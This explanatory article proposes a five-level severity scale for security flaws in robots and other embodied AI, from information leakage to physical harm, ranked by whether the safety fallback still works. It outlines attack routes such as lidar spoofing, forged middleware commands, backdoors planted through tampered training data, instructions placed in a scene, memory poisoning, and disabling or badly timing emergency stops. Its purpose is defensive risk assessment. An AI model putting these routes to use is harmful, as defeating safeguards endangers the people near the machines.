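# Severity levels for embodied AI vulnerabilities, from information leakage to physical harm

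## How a security flaw in a robot becomes a physical event, and the five levels of severity

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a drone or a driverless car. Like any computer system, the machine can have vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make it do what its owner did not permit. Exploiting a flaw in a laptop mostly affects data, but in a robot it may also halt a cleaning round, swing an arm or knock someone down. People deciding which flaws to fix first need a way to rank these outcomes. The ranking below has five levels, divided by reference to the safety fallback, meaning the functions that stop, slow or limit the machine when its normal control fails, such as an emergency stop, a force limit or a human who can take over.

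Engineers distinguish security from safety. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models and systems, defines security as guarding against deliberate compromise and safety as limiting unacceptable physical risk. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both, and in a robot the two overlap, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*. A false echo in a lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) may come from an attacker's laser or from an unlucky reflection, and the robot misreads the scene in the same way. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls such an error a "security-induced safety failure" when someone causes it on purpose. A severity scale can therefore grade the outcome regardless of who caused it, though the attacker still matters when estimating how likely the outcome is.

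### The control loop and the fallback beside it

An embodied AI system runs in a loop. Suppose the owner of a household robot asks it to put a mug in the dishwasher. Software uses signals from cameras and other sensors to estimate where the mug, the table edge and any nearby people are. A model, usually a large neural network trained on images and text, combines that estimate with the instruction to produce a plan. The next step of the plan becomes an action, such as a target position for the hand, and a controller converts the action into commands for each motor. The motors turn, the mug moves, and the loop starts again with a new camera frame of the changed scene.

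Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on robots built around large pre-trained models, divide the loop into perception, planning, policy (the part that picks the next action), kinematics control (the part that works out feasible joint movements) and execution. Middleware, the software that passes messages between these parts, ties them together, and outside infrastructure such as cloud services supports them. Liu and colleagues write the loop as a chain, which in words runs:

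$$\text{task, memory and observation} \to \text{picture of the world} \to \text{reasoning} \to \text{plan} \to \text{action} \to \text{robot} \to \text{surroundings}$$

In their notation, $u$ is the user's task, $m_t$ the stored context and memory, and $o_t$ the raw observation at time $t$. From these the system forms a structured picture of the world $s_t$, an internal line of reasoning $h_t$, a plan $p_t$ and an executable action $a_t$. The action changes the state of the robot, $r_{t+1}$, and then the physical environment, $x_{t+1}$, which supplies the next observation. In some robots, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, so $s_t$, $h_t$ and $p_t$ may never appear in a form that anyone could check.

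Attackers can enter at several places along this chain. Cameras, microphones, lidar and other sensors that deliver raw signals feed $o_t$. Sensors that report the machine's own position or joint angles feed $s_t$. Model interfaces, which deliver instructions, documents and remembered context to the model, carry $u$ and $m_t$. Control logic covers everything from the plan to the motors, including the middleware and any network link that can deliver a command. The further along the chain an attacker enters, the fewer steps remain that might detect a problem.

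Errors can also grow with each pass through the loop. Liu and colleagues describe attacks on perception in which a disturbed image changes the start of a movement, the movement changes the camera's viewpoint, and the next observation is off by more than the last. A related problem, according to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is that the perception software rarely passes its uncertainty on to the planner, so the robot commits to a fast movement when it should slow down and look again.

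The safety fallback is separate from this loop. It watches the machine or the space around it, and can override the motors whatever the model has decided. *Physical AI* calls this power "intervention authority", meaning who or what can modify, reject or replace an action, and adds that detecting an attack prevents harm only if someone or something can still intervene in time. *AI robots can go rogue*, an article from the Oxford Martin School, argues that the protective layer should work even when the AI is wrong. It proposes a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

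Real fallbacks are often less separate than that. A software monitor that reads the same forged picture of the world as the planner will approve the same bad action, and Liu and colleagues warn that a checker built on the same model family as the planner may share its weaknesses. An attacker can also target the fallback itself. Rapid7's *CVE-2020-10276*, an entry on a publicly catalogued flaw, describes a mobile robot whose safety controller kept its default password, which lets an intruder disable the emergency stop that should trigger when an object comes too close. Navigation keeps working, so the tampering can go unnoticed until the emergency stop is needed and fails.

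### Entry point, path and effect

It is tempting to name an attack after its ending ("the arm hit someone") or its technique ("a jailbreak"). Neither identifies where the attacker got in. Liu and colleagues describe an attack $\mathcal{A}$ by four things:

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$$

$B_0$ is the entry point, the first trust boundary that the attacker compromises. $M$ is the mechanism, $P$ the path through later parts of the system, and $E$ the final effect. For example, someone places a written sign in a room. The camera works and the software reads the words correctly, but the model treats them as an order. The entry point is the scene, the path runs through the plan and the action, and the effect is whatever the robot then does. If the attacker distorts the camera's pixels, the entry point is the camera, even if the robot makes the same movement. Fixing the first flaw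 requires a rule about who may give the robot orders, while fixing the second requires more robust perception.

Feng and colleagues trace three such routes to physical harm:

- From a sensor: a laser pulse creates a phantom obstacle, the planner believes in it, and the vehicle brakes hard.
- From the middleware: a program that has never proved its identity joins the robot's internal message system and sends a false speed setting, which drives a motor beyond its safe range. The model plays no part.
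- From training data: a tampered recording plants hidden behaviour in the model, which stays dormant until a particular scene sets it off, far in time and place from the original compromise.

All three can end in harm or in something trivial, so the entry point alone does not determine severity.

The same component can fail in different ways, so naming the component does not specify the flaw. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists two attacks on an autonomous agent's memory. An attacker who reads the memory obtains logs and private user data, while one who writes to it can make the robot repeat unsafe behaviour for a long time.

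Many attacks succeed against the model but have no physical effect, because the arm cannot reach, a collision check intervenes, or the robot lacks a skill the plan requires. Liu and colleagues therefore report two measures: the share of test tasks in which the robot's plan meets the attacker's goal, and the share in which the final state of the world does. A study that counts every failure to refuse as a successful attack will overstate the danger.

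The attacker's purpose matters too. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, describes a hijacked delivery robot that takes a safe and efficient route to the wrong room. A guard that checks only for dangerous motion would not detect this attack. The study also describes false warnings that make a robot stop, wait or circle without entering an unsafe state.

Severity also depends on the robot's surroundings. Ma and colleagues observe that identical actions can have very different consequences in different physical states. *EnvTrap* (2026) tested this by leaving the robot's software alone and rearranging the scene so that an ordinary action would do damage. The models succeeded in the safe scenes 85.9% of the time on average and triggered the trap at an average rate of 83.6%. The paper's measure of similarity between the action sequences in the two conditions averaged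 86.1%, so the robots did nearly the same thing both times, and the arrangement of the scene determined whether it was harmful.

### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad the consequence of a flaw can be. Risk also counts how likely it is. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), a paper on limiting the damage that failing robots do, keeps the two apart in its mathematics. It assumes that a failure has happened and computes

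$$P_t(x_t, e_i, r_j \mid \text{Failure} = \text{True}),$$

the probability that robot part $r_j$ then harms a nearby person or object $e_i$, given the robot's state $x_t$. A separate factor, $S(e_i, r_j)$, expresses how much the harm would matter. Hot coffee and iced water may be equally likely to spill, but $S$ is larger for the coffee.

The same bookkeeping carries over to security with one more term, because an attack needs an attacker:

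$$\text{risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{attack}) \times S$$

The five levels leave out the first factor. They mostly describe $S$, but they also include one aspect of the middle factor, namely whether any barrier remains between a successful attack and a person. There is some justice in objecting that this mixes two factors, but the choice is deliberate. An assessor can inspect a barrier but usually has to guess the probability of an attack.

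The research literature is little help with that guess. Of the 58 attack studies that Liu and colleagues collected, 29 concern cameras and other sensors and only six concern middleware, networks and outside services. They warn against reading these counts as attack probabilities, since the counts reflect what researchers find interesting and easy to measure.

### Five levels and a test for each

Several published scales grade the harm robots can do to people and property. *ANNIE* (2025) ranks unsafe actions largely by how close people are. Critical violations break the safe distance and could bring a person into contact with a hazardous tool, while the mildest category covers equipment damage and failed tasks with nobody nearby. *LEASH* (2026) classifies each robot run as harm, safe success, or safe but incomplete, which usefully separates robots that only fail a task from those that hurt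 somebody. It also counts potential harm as harm, such as carrying a knife over a person's hand, even if the knife never falls.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of remotely controlled four-legged robots, rates the consequences of attacks as low, medium, high or critical. The rating depends on whether the damage can be undone, how far it spreads, how long it lasts and how hard it is to detect. Injury to a person counts as critical because it is irreversible. The scheme gives extra weight to human safety, but it also rates economic and strategic losses, so espionage can be rated critical in one category even if the robot moves normally throughout.

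Robot makers' own rules stay closer to ordinary computer security. ECOVACS (2024), which makes household robots, reserves its top device rating for flaws such as remote control combined with data theft, permanent disabling of the device, or substantial financial loss to users, and it has no level for injury. AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) covers humanoid robots, including their safety control modules, but the company still asks people who report a flaw to describe its impact as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also asks for a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS, the usual 0-to-10 rating for software flaws) if they have one. The concern that such scores miss physical damage goes back at least to *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (2018), which proposed the Robot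 Vulnerability Scoring System.

None of these scales starts its high-risk tier at the point where the fallback fails. Neither the English nor the Chinese literature (where the phrase would be 安全兜底失效) appears to contain such a scale, although a Chinese national standard might. The table below therefore presents a scale assembled from the published ones, with that boundary added. Levels 4 and 5 form the high-risk tier.

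| Level | What the flaw allows | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information leakage | An outsider learns something while the machine behaves as intended | Can someone see, hear or copy what they should not, with no change in what the machine does? |
| 2. Loss of function | The machine stops or fails at its task without dangerous movement | Can someone stop or stall the machine, and is it harmless when stopped? |
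| 3. Unsafe behaviour, fallback intact | An attacker changes decisions or motion, but the fallback contains the result | Can someone change what the machine does, and would the fallback still catch the worst of it? |
| 4. Fallback failure | The flaw removes the fallback, or produces a hazard that the fallback cannot catch | Can someone disable, blind, override or outrun the fallback? |
| 5. Physical harm | A demonstrated or credible path leads to injury or serious damage | Is there a path to injury or serious damage with no barrier left? |

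An assessor starts with the question for level 5 and works down, stopping at the first yes. If a flaw leaks video and also lets a stranger steer the robot, the steering determines its level.

The scale ranks flaws by how close they come to causing physical harm, which puts information leaks at level 1, the lowest. Level 1 should not be read as "minor". Someone whose bedroom appears on the internet would reasonably prefer a robot that had stopped working, so privacy damage needs its own assessment. A leak may also expose a password that gives access to the robot's controls, in which case the flaw's level depends on what the password allows.

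The choice between levels 3 and 4 depends on whether the machine's fallback would work when needed, not merely on whether it has one. Often this comes down to how much time there is to respond. Sabouri estimates that a four-legged robot can fall less than half a second after receiving false lidar data, and less than a tenth of a second after an injected command forces a change of gait. No operator reacts that fast, so human takeover is not a working fallback against these attacks on such a robot.

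At level 4, unlike level 5, something may still prevent injury after the fallback is gone, such as a fence, an empty room or the machine's low weight. On the facts that Rapid7 gives, the robot with the default password belongs on level 4. Its emergency stop no longer protects anyone, but its navigation still works, so something else has to go wrong before the robot hits a person. As in *LEASH*, a credible path to injury is enough for level 5, even if nobody has been hurt.

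### One flaw in three machines

An invented example shows how the tests work. Three machines share the flaw of accepting commands over the local network without checking who sent them. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the entry point $B_0$ is the network link, the mechanism $M$ is a forged command, and the path $P$ runs through the controller to the motors. These terms are the same for all three machines, and only the effect $E$ varies.

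The first machine is a robot vacuum with a camera. An intruder can watch the living room and drive the vacuum, but cannot use the network to switch off its bumper switch or the sensors that keep it from rolling down stairs, because these act directly on the motors. A 4-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what a mug gains in falling 6 centimetres. The flaw is level 3 because the intruder controls the motion but the fallback, the bumper switch and stair sensors, keeps it within safe limits. Most owners would mind the camera far more than the driving, so the separate privacy assessment matters more here than the severity level.

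The factory arm works inside a fence. Such arms can strike with more than 10,000 newtons, according to Sabouri's comparison of robot types, which is easily enough to kill. But opening the gate trips a switch that cuts the motor power through wiring separate from the network, and a separate safety controller limits the arm's speed and working area. The intruder can ruin a batch of parts but cannot make the arm hit a worker. This flaw is therefore level 3, the same as the vacuum cleaner's. If the factory later routes the gate switch through the same network, an intruder can suppress its signal and the flaw rises to level 4. If staff also walk into the cell every shift, trusting the gate to have cut the power, it is level 5.

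The humanoid is in a family home and weighs 50 kilograms. Its stop button cuts power to the motors, which makes it fall over. If its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 245 joules. Sabouri puts the energy of a 50-kilogram four-legged robot running at 3 metres per second at 225 joules, enough to cause severe injury. An attacker who exploits the flaw can walk the humanoid into someone on the stairs, and pressing the stop button may bring it down on top of them. The home has no fence and nobody keeps a set distance, so there is no other barrier. The flaw is level 5 because the stop button cannot prevent this harm and nothing else is in place to do so.

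A similar case has occurred with real products, though the machines varied less. CERT CVE's *CVE-2025-35027* describes a flaw in firmware shared by several robots from the Chinese maker Unitree, including the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range can gain complete control of any of these four models. The CVE entry gives all of them the same CVSS base score, 7.3, and the score is the same whether a robot is in a locked laboratory or a shopping centre.

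A severity level describes a flaw in a particular deployment. Sabouri gives the example of an attacker who intercepts the link between operator and robot. The consequences are modest if the robot is patrolling an unoccupied warehouse, but could be catastrophic if it is disposing of a bomb near civilians. A maker who publishes one level for a product therefore has to state the setting it assumes, and a buyer who uses the product in a different setting has to assess the level again.

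The other caution is that level 2 treats a stopped machine as harmless, which is usually true of a wheeled robot on a flat floor but not of every robot. In Sabouri's comparison, recovery from failure is trivial for wheeled robots, complex for four-legged ones and impossible for drones, since a drone that fails in the air will probably be destroyed when it crashes. Even an emergency stop that works correctly can do damage. For example, a four-legged robot that halts on a staircase because of a phantom obstacle may topple. In such cases an attacker can cause harm by triggering the fallback, without having to defeat it.

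A surgical robot that freezes with an instrument inside a patient can cause harm without moving. An assessor who looked only for dangerous motion would rate this flaw level 2, so the test is whether the machine is harmless when stopped. If it is not, stopping is itself a hazard that the fallback cannot catch, and the flaw starts at level 4. It reaches level 5 if the surgical team cannot manually withdraw the instrument in time. A flaw that stops a drone in flight also reaches level 5 if the drone is over a crowd.

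## Why the failure of the safety fallback divides moderate from high risk

The line between levels 3 and 4 follows the logic of functional safety, the engineering discipline that makes protective functions work when they are needed. Engineers in this field assume that control systems will go wrong, as when a sensor drifts or a program hangs, and that people will walk into spaces that should be empty. They use the term "demand" for each occasion when a protective function has to act. A machine with good protection may face many demands a year without hurting anyone. If the protection is lost, the demands continue and any of them can end in injury.

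According to Feng and colleagues, functional safety developed around random hardware failures and systematic software faults. Its main standards include IEC 61508, which is general, and ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots. A deliberate attacker behaves differently from both kinds of fault, so the argument for the threshold needs some revision before it applies to security.

### The kinds of fallback

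The most familiar fallback is the emergency stop, usually a red button that a person presses. In a protective stop, a light curtain (a row of beams across an opening) or a scanner senses someone coming too close and automatically signals the robot through a dedicated safety input. The robot manual in ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions* describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace other safeguards. This is sensible because a button only helps if somebody notices the danger and can reach it.

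IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

- Category 0 removes power at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on, so that it holds its position.

Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, uses category 1 for the emergency button and category 2 for the protective stop. It reserves category 0 for cases where the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety system itself has a fault. In a category 0 stop, the arm can leave its programmed path because every joint brakes as fast as it can, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The security advantage of category 0 is that cutting the power works even if the robot's main computer has crashed or is under someone else's control. Category 1 needs a working controller until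 the arm stands still, and category 2 needs one for as long as the stop lasts.

Other fallbacks limit the machine without halting it. *ANNIE* summarises the four modes of shared work in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work close to people. In one, the robot halts whenever a person enters its space. In another, the person guides the arm by hand. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows as people approach, and under power and force limiting, it may touch them, but only gently. The specification also lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can take. The current edition of ISO 10218-1, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for the reliability of control systems, normal and emergency stops, and what happens when the power fails.

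A watchdog timer monitors a regular signal from another part of the system and triggers a stop if the signal is late or missing.

Driverless cars need a more elaborate fallback, because a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Their fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition, a state in which the remaining risk is acceptable. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car pulling over to the roadside.

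The remaining kind of fallback is human takeover. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, ties it to the car industry's levels of automation. At level 2 the driver remains responsible for control, while at level 4 the system must handle its own fallback within the conditions it was built for. A flaw that blocks the driver's controls therefore removes the fallback from a level 2 car. In a level 4 car with no driver, the equivalent flaw prevents the car from pulling over.

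### The arithmetic of a working fallback

The value of a fallback can be put into numbers. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, give the standard relation for a single protective function: the rate of hazardous events equals the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function does not work when it is needed. Not every hazardous event injures someone, so a third factor turns hazards into harm:

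$$H = D \times p \times c$$

$H$ is the number of injuries per year, $D$ the number of dangerous demands per year, $p$ the probability of failure on demand, and $c$ the chance that an uncaught demand injures someone.

Suppose that people reach into the path of a robot arm ten times a year, and that one uncaught demand in ten would injure somebody. With a failure probability of 0.001, the fallback misses one demand in a thousand:

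$$H = 10 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.001 \text{ injuries per year}$$

That is one injury in a thousand years. Now an intruder switches the fallback off, so $p$ becomes 1:

$$H = 10 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 1 \text{ injury per year}$$

The expected harm has risen a thousandfold, although the arm is no faster and people are no more careless. The owner would presumably take the robot out of service after the first injury, so the second figure applies only until someone notices the problem.

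IEC 61508 grades protective functions by their failure probability, in bands called safety integrity levels (SIL). *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group called The 61508 Association, lists the bands as follows.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which risk falls |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |
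| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 |

The failure probability of 0.001 in the example is the lowest value in the SIL 2 band. A disabled fallback has a risk reduction factor of 1, meaning it does not reduce risk, and it falls outside the table.

Lundteigen and colleagues give an example of how strict these numbers are. A safety valve on a gas flare is backed up by a second, mechanical device, and both must fail together less than once in 10,000 years. With ten demands a year, the valve function needs a failure probability of 0.001. With twenty, it needs 0.0005, which raises the requirement to SIL 3.

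Standards for machinery usually count dangerous failures per hour instead, because a robot's protective functions may act many times a day. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study by engineers at Siemens, cites a certified emergency-stop system with 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 15,500 years of continuous running. Such figures are calculated from the known failure rates of switches and circuits, so they don't measure how long the system would withstand an attacker with access to its network.

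### How an attacker breaks the formula

Multiplying $D$, $p$ and $c$ is valid only if the three are independent. They roughly are for random faults, because a worn relay is no more likely to fail when someone is reaching into the machine. An attack can break that independence, because the attacker can wait until someone reaches in.

In simulations by Sun and colleagues, the danger of an emergency stop depended heavily on when it happened. They stopped a Unitree G1 humanoid at different points as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it across a room and put it down. In their evenly sampled data, about 28% of stops ended in a collision or a fall. Stops were most dangerous around picking up and putting down, mostly because the upper body struck something while the legs stood still. Stops during steady walking were much safer. A random fault would carry the average risk, but an attacker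 who can trigger the stop can choose the most dangerous moment. The choice of timing also affects $c$, since an attacker can act when somebody is standing next to the robot.

The more serious problem is that one attacker can cause the demand and the failure together. The general rule for two events is

$$P(\text{demand and failure}) = P(\text{demand}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{demand}).$$

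The harm-rate formula replaces the last term with the everyday failure probability. But if the same intruder sends the arm towards a worker and suppresses the protective stop, the last term is close to 1, even if the hardware scores well in the SIL table.

Engineers know a milder version of this as common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats several protections at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protection at the underground experiments of the Large Hadron Collider, insists that having two barriers does not make them independent. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances that each barrier fails for reasons of its own, and $q_{cc}$ the chance that something defeats both. The chance that both fail is then

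$$q = q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\, q_1 q_2.$$

If two barriers each fail independently once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000. A common cause that disables both once in 1,000 demands raises that rate to about 11 in 10,000, eleven times as high. Improving either barrier alone would then barely lower the rate, because most joint failures come from the common cause.

Common causes of failure also dominate in ordinary engineering. The 61508 Association works through a system with two shut-off valves, either of which is enough to make the plant safe, and assumes that 10% of failures affect both. The pair has a failure probability of 0.00105, and the example's inputs imply that common causes account for about nine tenths of it. The calculation does not include an attacker, who could act as a common cause by deliberately making both valves fail.

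An attacker often reaches both systems through a shared network or computer. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, studied this in chemical plants, where one system controls the process and another shuts it down in an emergency. The industry gives the two systems separate sensors, processors, valves and power supplies, but commonly joins them by a data link to exchange readings. An intruder can attack the safety system directly, or take over the control system first and cross the link. The second route may be easier because the safety system trusts messages from the control system.

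Ignoring the link between the control and safety systems can make the chance of losing both look far too low. For a test reactor, they estimate a 0.033 chance of a successful direct attack on the control system. Suppose, as an illustration, that an intruder who gets that far has a 0.28 chance of crossing to the safety system (their estimate for the opposite direction), and that there is no other way into the safety system. The chance that the intruder defeats both systems is then about 0.0092, which is also the overall chance that the safety system is defeated. An analyst who assumed independence would multiply 0.033 by 0.0092 and get 0.0003, which is about thirty times too low.

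The absolute figures deserve little weight. Tantawy and colleagues admit that there are no agreed data on attack success rates, unlike valve failure rates, and they based their own estimates partly on penetration tests. More elaborate statistics do not solve this problem. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) makes progress by treating cyberattacks and faults in connected vehicles as dependent events, but it leaves out persistent attacks intended to cause physical damage.

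An assessor can still trace the system's connections to check whether one point of entry lets an intruder both create the hazard and reach the function that should catch it. If it does, the flaw belongs on level 4. Liu and colleagues list the logic that halts a robot among the things an attacker can target directly, so a stop function needs the same scrutiny as the planner or the motors. Fallbacks that need no software do best on this test. Li and colleagues point to physical stops, force limits and emergency brakes as protection that works independently of the AI, although a force limit is independent only if the AI's computer cannot change the setting.

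### Failures that stay hidden

Operators notice a broken motor the next time the robot has to move, but a broken emergency stop may go unnoticed for months because the robot works normally without it. Engineers call this a latent failure, and the mobile robot whose default password exposed its emergency stop is an example.

The usual remedy is to test the protective function at regular intervals. If dangerous hidden failures occur at a rate $\lambda$ and somebody tests the function every $\tau$ hours, then

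$$p \approx \frac{\lambda \tau}{2}.$$

The factor of one half is there because a random failure occurs, on average, midway between two tests. In the example from Lundteigen and colleagues, the failure rates of the sensor, the logic and the valve add up to 4.1 per million hours. Keeping $p$ at 0.001 then requires a test every 488 hours, about eighteen times a year. The researchers doubt that such frequent testing is practical, since it also wears out the equipment, and suggest counting each successful response to a real demand as a test.

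An intruder is not bound by this schedule and could disable the function just after a test, nearly three weeks before the next one. At ten demands a year, a little over half a demand would occur in that time on average. With yearly tests, the average would be ten.

Tests also miss faults. In the 61508 Association's example, the whole safety system reduces risk by a factor of 717 if every test finds every fault. The factor drops to 295 when tests find only 85% of valve faults, 90% of sensor faults and 98% of logic faults, and the missed faults remain until somebody restores the equipment to as-new condition. A deliberate change may be even harder to find. A technician who presses a dead emergency button will notice that it doesn't work, but may miss that someone has shrunk the zone in which a scanner reacts to people.

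For this reason, a level 4 flaw counts as level 4 from the day it exists, even if the robot has always operated normally. Normal operation is some evidence that the control loop works, but very little evidence that the fallback does, because the fallback has not yet had to act. Designers can shorten the time a failure stays hidden by making the fallback check itself continuously and stop the machine when a check fails, as a watchdog does when its signal goes missing. The failure then causes an inconvenient stop instead of going unnoticed, but an attacker also gains an easier way to halt the robot.

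### A humanoid that loses power falls over

The household humanoid that falls when someone presses its stop button is a good objection to the threshold, which seems to rest on the assumption that stopping a machine makes it safe. Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. A factory arm needs no energy or computation to stay safe once its power is cut, but a humanoid is safe only while its balancing software works. Halting abruptly in mid-stride can cause the fall, so the robot may have to finish its step first. Wheeled machines are not entirely free of the problem. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over to reach its minimal risk condition.

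The objection refutes only the idea that a fallback means cutting the power. For a humanoid, the fallback is a balanced stop, so the threshold applies to that. A flaw that lets an attacker corrupt the balancing software removes the fallback and belongs on level 4 or 5. Many control flaws in humanoids will therefore be high-risk. In the Siemens work cell, for example, the program that receives the stop command runs on the same ordinary onboard computer as the balancing software.

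The evidence that balanced stops work is encouraging but thin. Ding and colleagues cut communication with a Unitree G1 in four different ways, three times each, and the robot always came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes out of twelve are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%, and even SIL 1 requires less than 10%. The trials also tested a lost signal rather than a false one, which is harder to handle. The robot may also stop too late. The team puts the worst-case response to someone crossing the light curtain at about 1.1 seconds. At the relevant standard's walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the 1.5-metre width of the cell.

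Sun and colleagues tried to make stopping safer with a neural network that predicts whether a stop would succeed and triggers one before the robot enters a state where stopping would fail. At the strictest setting, the network caught 99.4% of the unsafe states in simulation but also rejected 38% of the safe ones. They argue that a detection rate above 99% meets the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2, but this is too generous because the network caught only 94.1% on recordings from the real robot, which would fit SIL 1 at best. In simulation, the rate fell to 74.7% when the floor had more grip than usual. Ding and colleagues, a team that includes three of the same researchers, concede that a monitor trained on data does not by itself support certification.

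*Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article by the chief technology officer of the robot-safety company FORT Robotics, proposes a different remedy. It argues that a category 0 stop may be worse than the original danger, and that robots should slow down, reroute or pause according to the situation. This makes sense mechanically, but the article also proposes that robots check in with a site-wide controller over wireless links, and it treats safety as a "networked utility". That would give an attacker a shared path for defeating a control system and its fallback together.

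Safety standards have not caught up with self-balancing robots. Ding and colleagues note that ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 are both based on the assumption that a machine is safe once it stops. When ISO proposed a new standard, ISO 25785-1, it observed that no existing one covered self-balancing industrial robots. The resulting committee draft applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a humanoid in a family home falls outside it. China may fill this gap sooner. In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a Xinhua news agency report, 周 and 张 (2026) describe a consultation in December 2026 on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids, including their mechanical and electrical safety.

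### A force limit does not recognise a knife

Power and force limiting restricts how hard a robot can push, but whether a push injures someone also depends on what the robot is holding. A push of 50 newtons through a soft pad of one square centimetre produces a pressure of 0.5 megapascals. Through a knife tip of a tenth of a square millimetre, the same push produces 500 megapascals, a thousand times as much. A robot can also tip boiling water over someone's arm without touching them. The force limit does not malfunction in either case. Exponent uses the term functional insufficiency for this kind of problem, in which a system works as designed but still falls short of what the situation requires.

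The definition of level 4 already covers this because it includes hazards that the fallback cannot prevent. A force limit protects against bumps and squeezes, so a flaw that lets an attacker redirect an arm holding a sponge can stay at level 3. If the arm holds a knife near people, the flaw starts at level 4, and it reaches level 5 if nothing else keeps the knife away from them. *ANNIE*'s safe-distance rule for hazardous tools is based on a similar reading of ISO/TS 15066.

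A general-purpose robot can pick up almost anything, and an assessor cannot list every object in a kitchen. A cautious assessor would assume that the robot will pick up the most dangerous object it can lift and might plausibly find there, unless the maker can reliably prevent this.

### Leaked cameras and whole fleets

A leaked camera feed is level 1, even though it may lead to worse harm than a blow from a robot arm. A stalker can use it to learn when someone is alone, and a burglar can use it to learn when nobody is home. The leak stays at level 1 because a person then does the harm, and the robot's fallback, such as an emergency stop, cannot prevent it. The scale is meant to show whether the machine can still be contained, and putting such leaks on level 4 would make it useless for that purpose.

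That reply justifies the scale only if someone carries out the separate privacy assessment, and even then it doesn't comfort the victim. The planned Chinese standards cover privacy and safety separately but make both compulsory. According to 周 and 张, the ethics standard would require automatic protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data and irreversible destruction of data when a robot is scrapped, while other standards cover mechanical and electrical safety.

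Numbers create a different problem. Imagine a level 3 flaw that lets an attacker cause one dangerous movement in each of 10,000 robots, whose fallbacks work independently and fail once in a thousand demands. One uncaught movement in ten injures someone. The expected harm is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 1 \text{ injury}.$$

A level 4 flaw in a single robot without a working fallback gives $1 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$ injuries. The fleet gives ten times as many. The two would be equal if the fleet had $1/p$ robots, or 1,000 in this case.

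So the objection is right about priorities. Severity describes what a flaw can do to the people around one machine, and anyone deciding what to fix first also has to consider how many machines have the flaw. But the calculation gives another reason to examine the fallback closely. Robots of the same model usually share a safety design, so if the attacker finds a way past it, $p$ becomes 1 for all 10,000 at once, and the expected harm rises from one injury to a thousand.

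### The rival threshold: remote control without login

A simpler rule would rate a vulnerability as high risk whenever it lets a stranger move the robot remotely without logging in. This fits the concerns of security researchers well. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), which reports ten vulnerabilities in the Unitree Go2 robot dog, calls for authenticated control paths, meaning that the robot should check who is giving it orders. The rule is also easy to apply, because a tester can often find out from the network alone whether a robot obeys strangers, while judging a fallback may require wiring diagrams, safety documents and access to the machine.

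The two thresholds often agree, but the exceptions are revealing.

| Flaw | Movement without login | Failure of the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger can drive a small robot vacuum, but its bumper and stair sensors still work | High | Moderate (level 3) |
| Someone with a maintenance login can switch off a robot arm's protective stop | Moderate | High (level 4 or 5) |
| A false lidar echo makes a four-legged robot halt and topple on a staircase | Moderate | High (level 4 or 5) |
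| A stranger can walk a household humanoid into people, and it has no independent stop | High | High (level 5) |

The login rule underrates the middle two cases because it measures access, which affects how likely an attack is but not how much harm it can do. A login gives little protection if the password is in the manual, and an attacker who deceives a sensor does not need to log in. The rule overrates the first case, giving a nuisance the same severity as a humanoid that nobody can stop.

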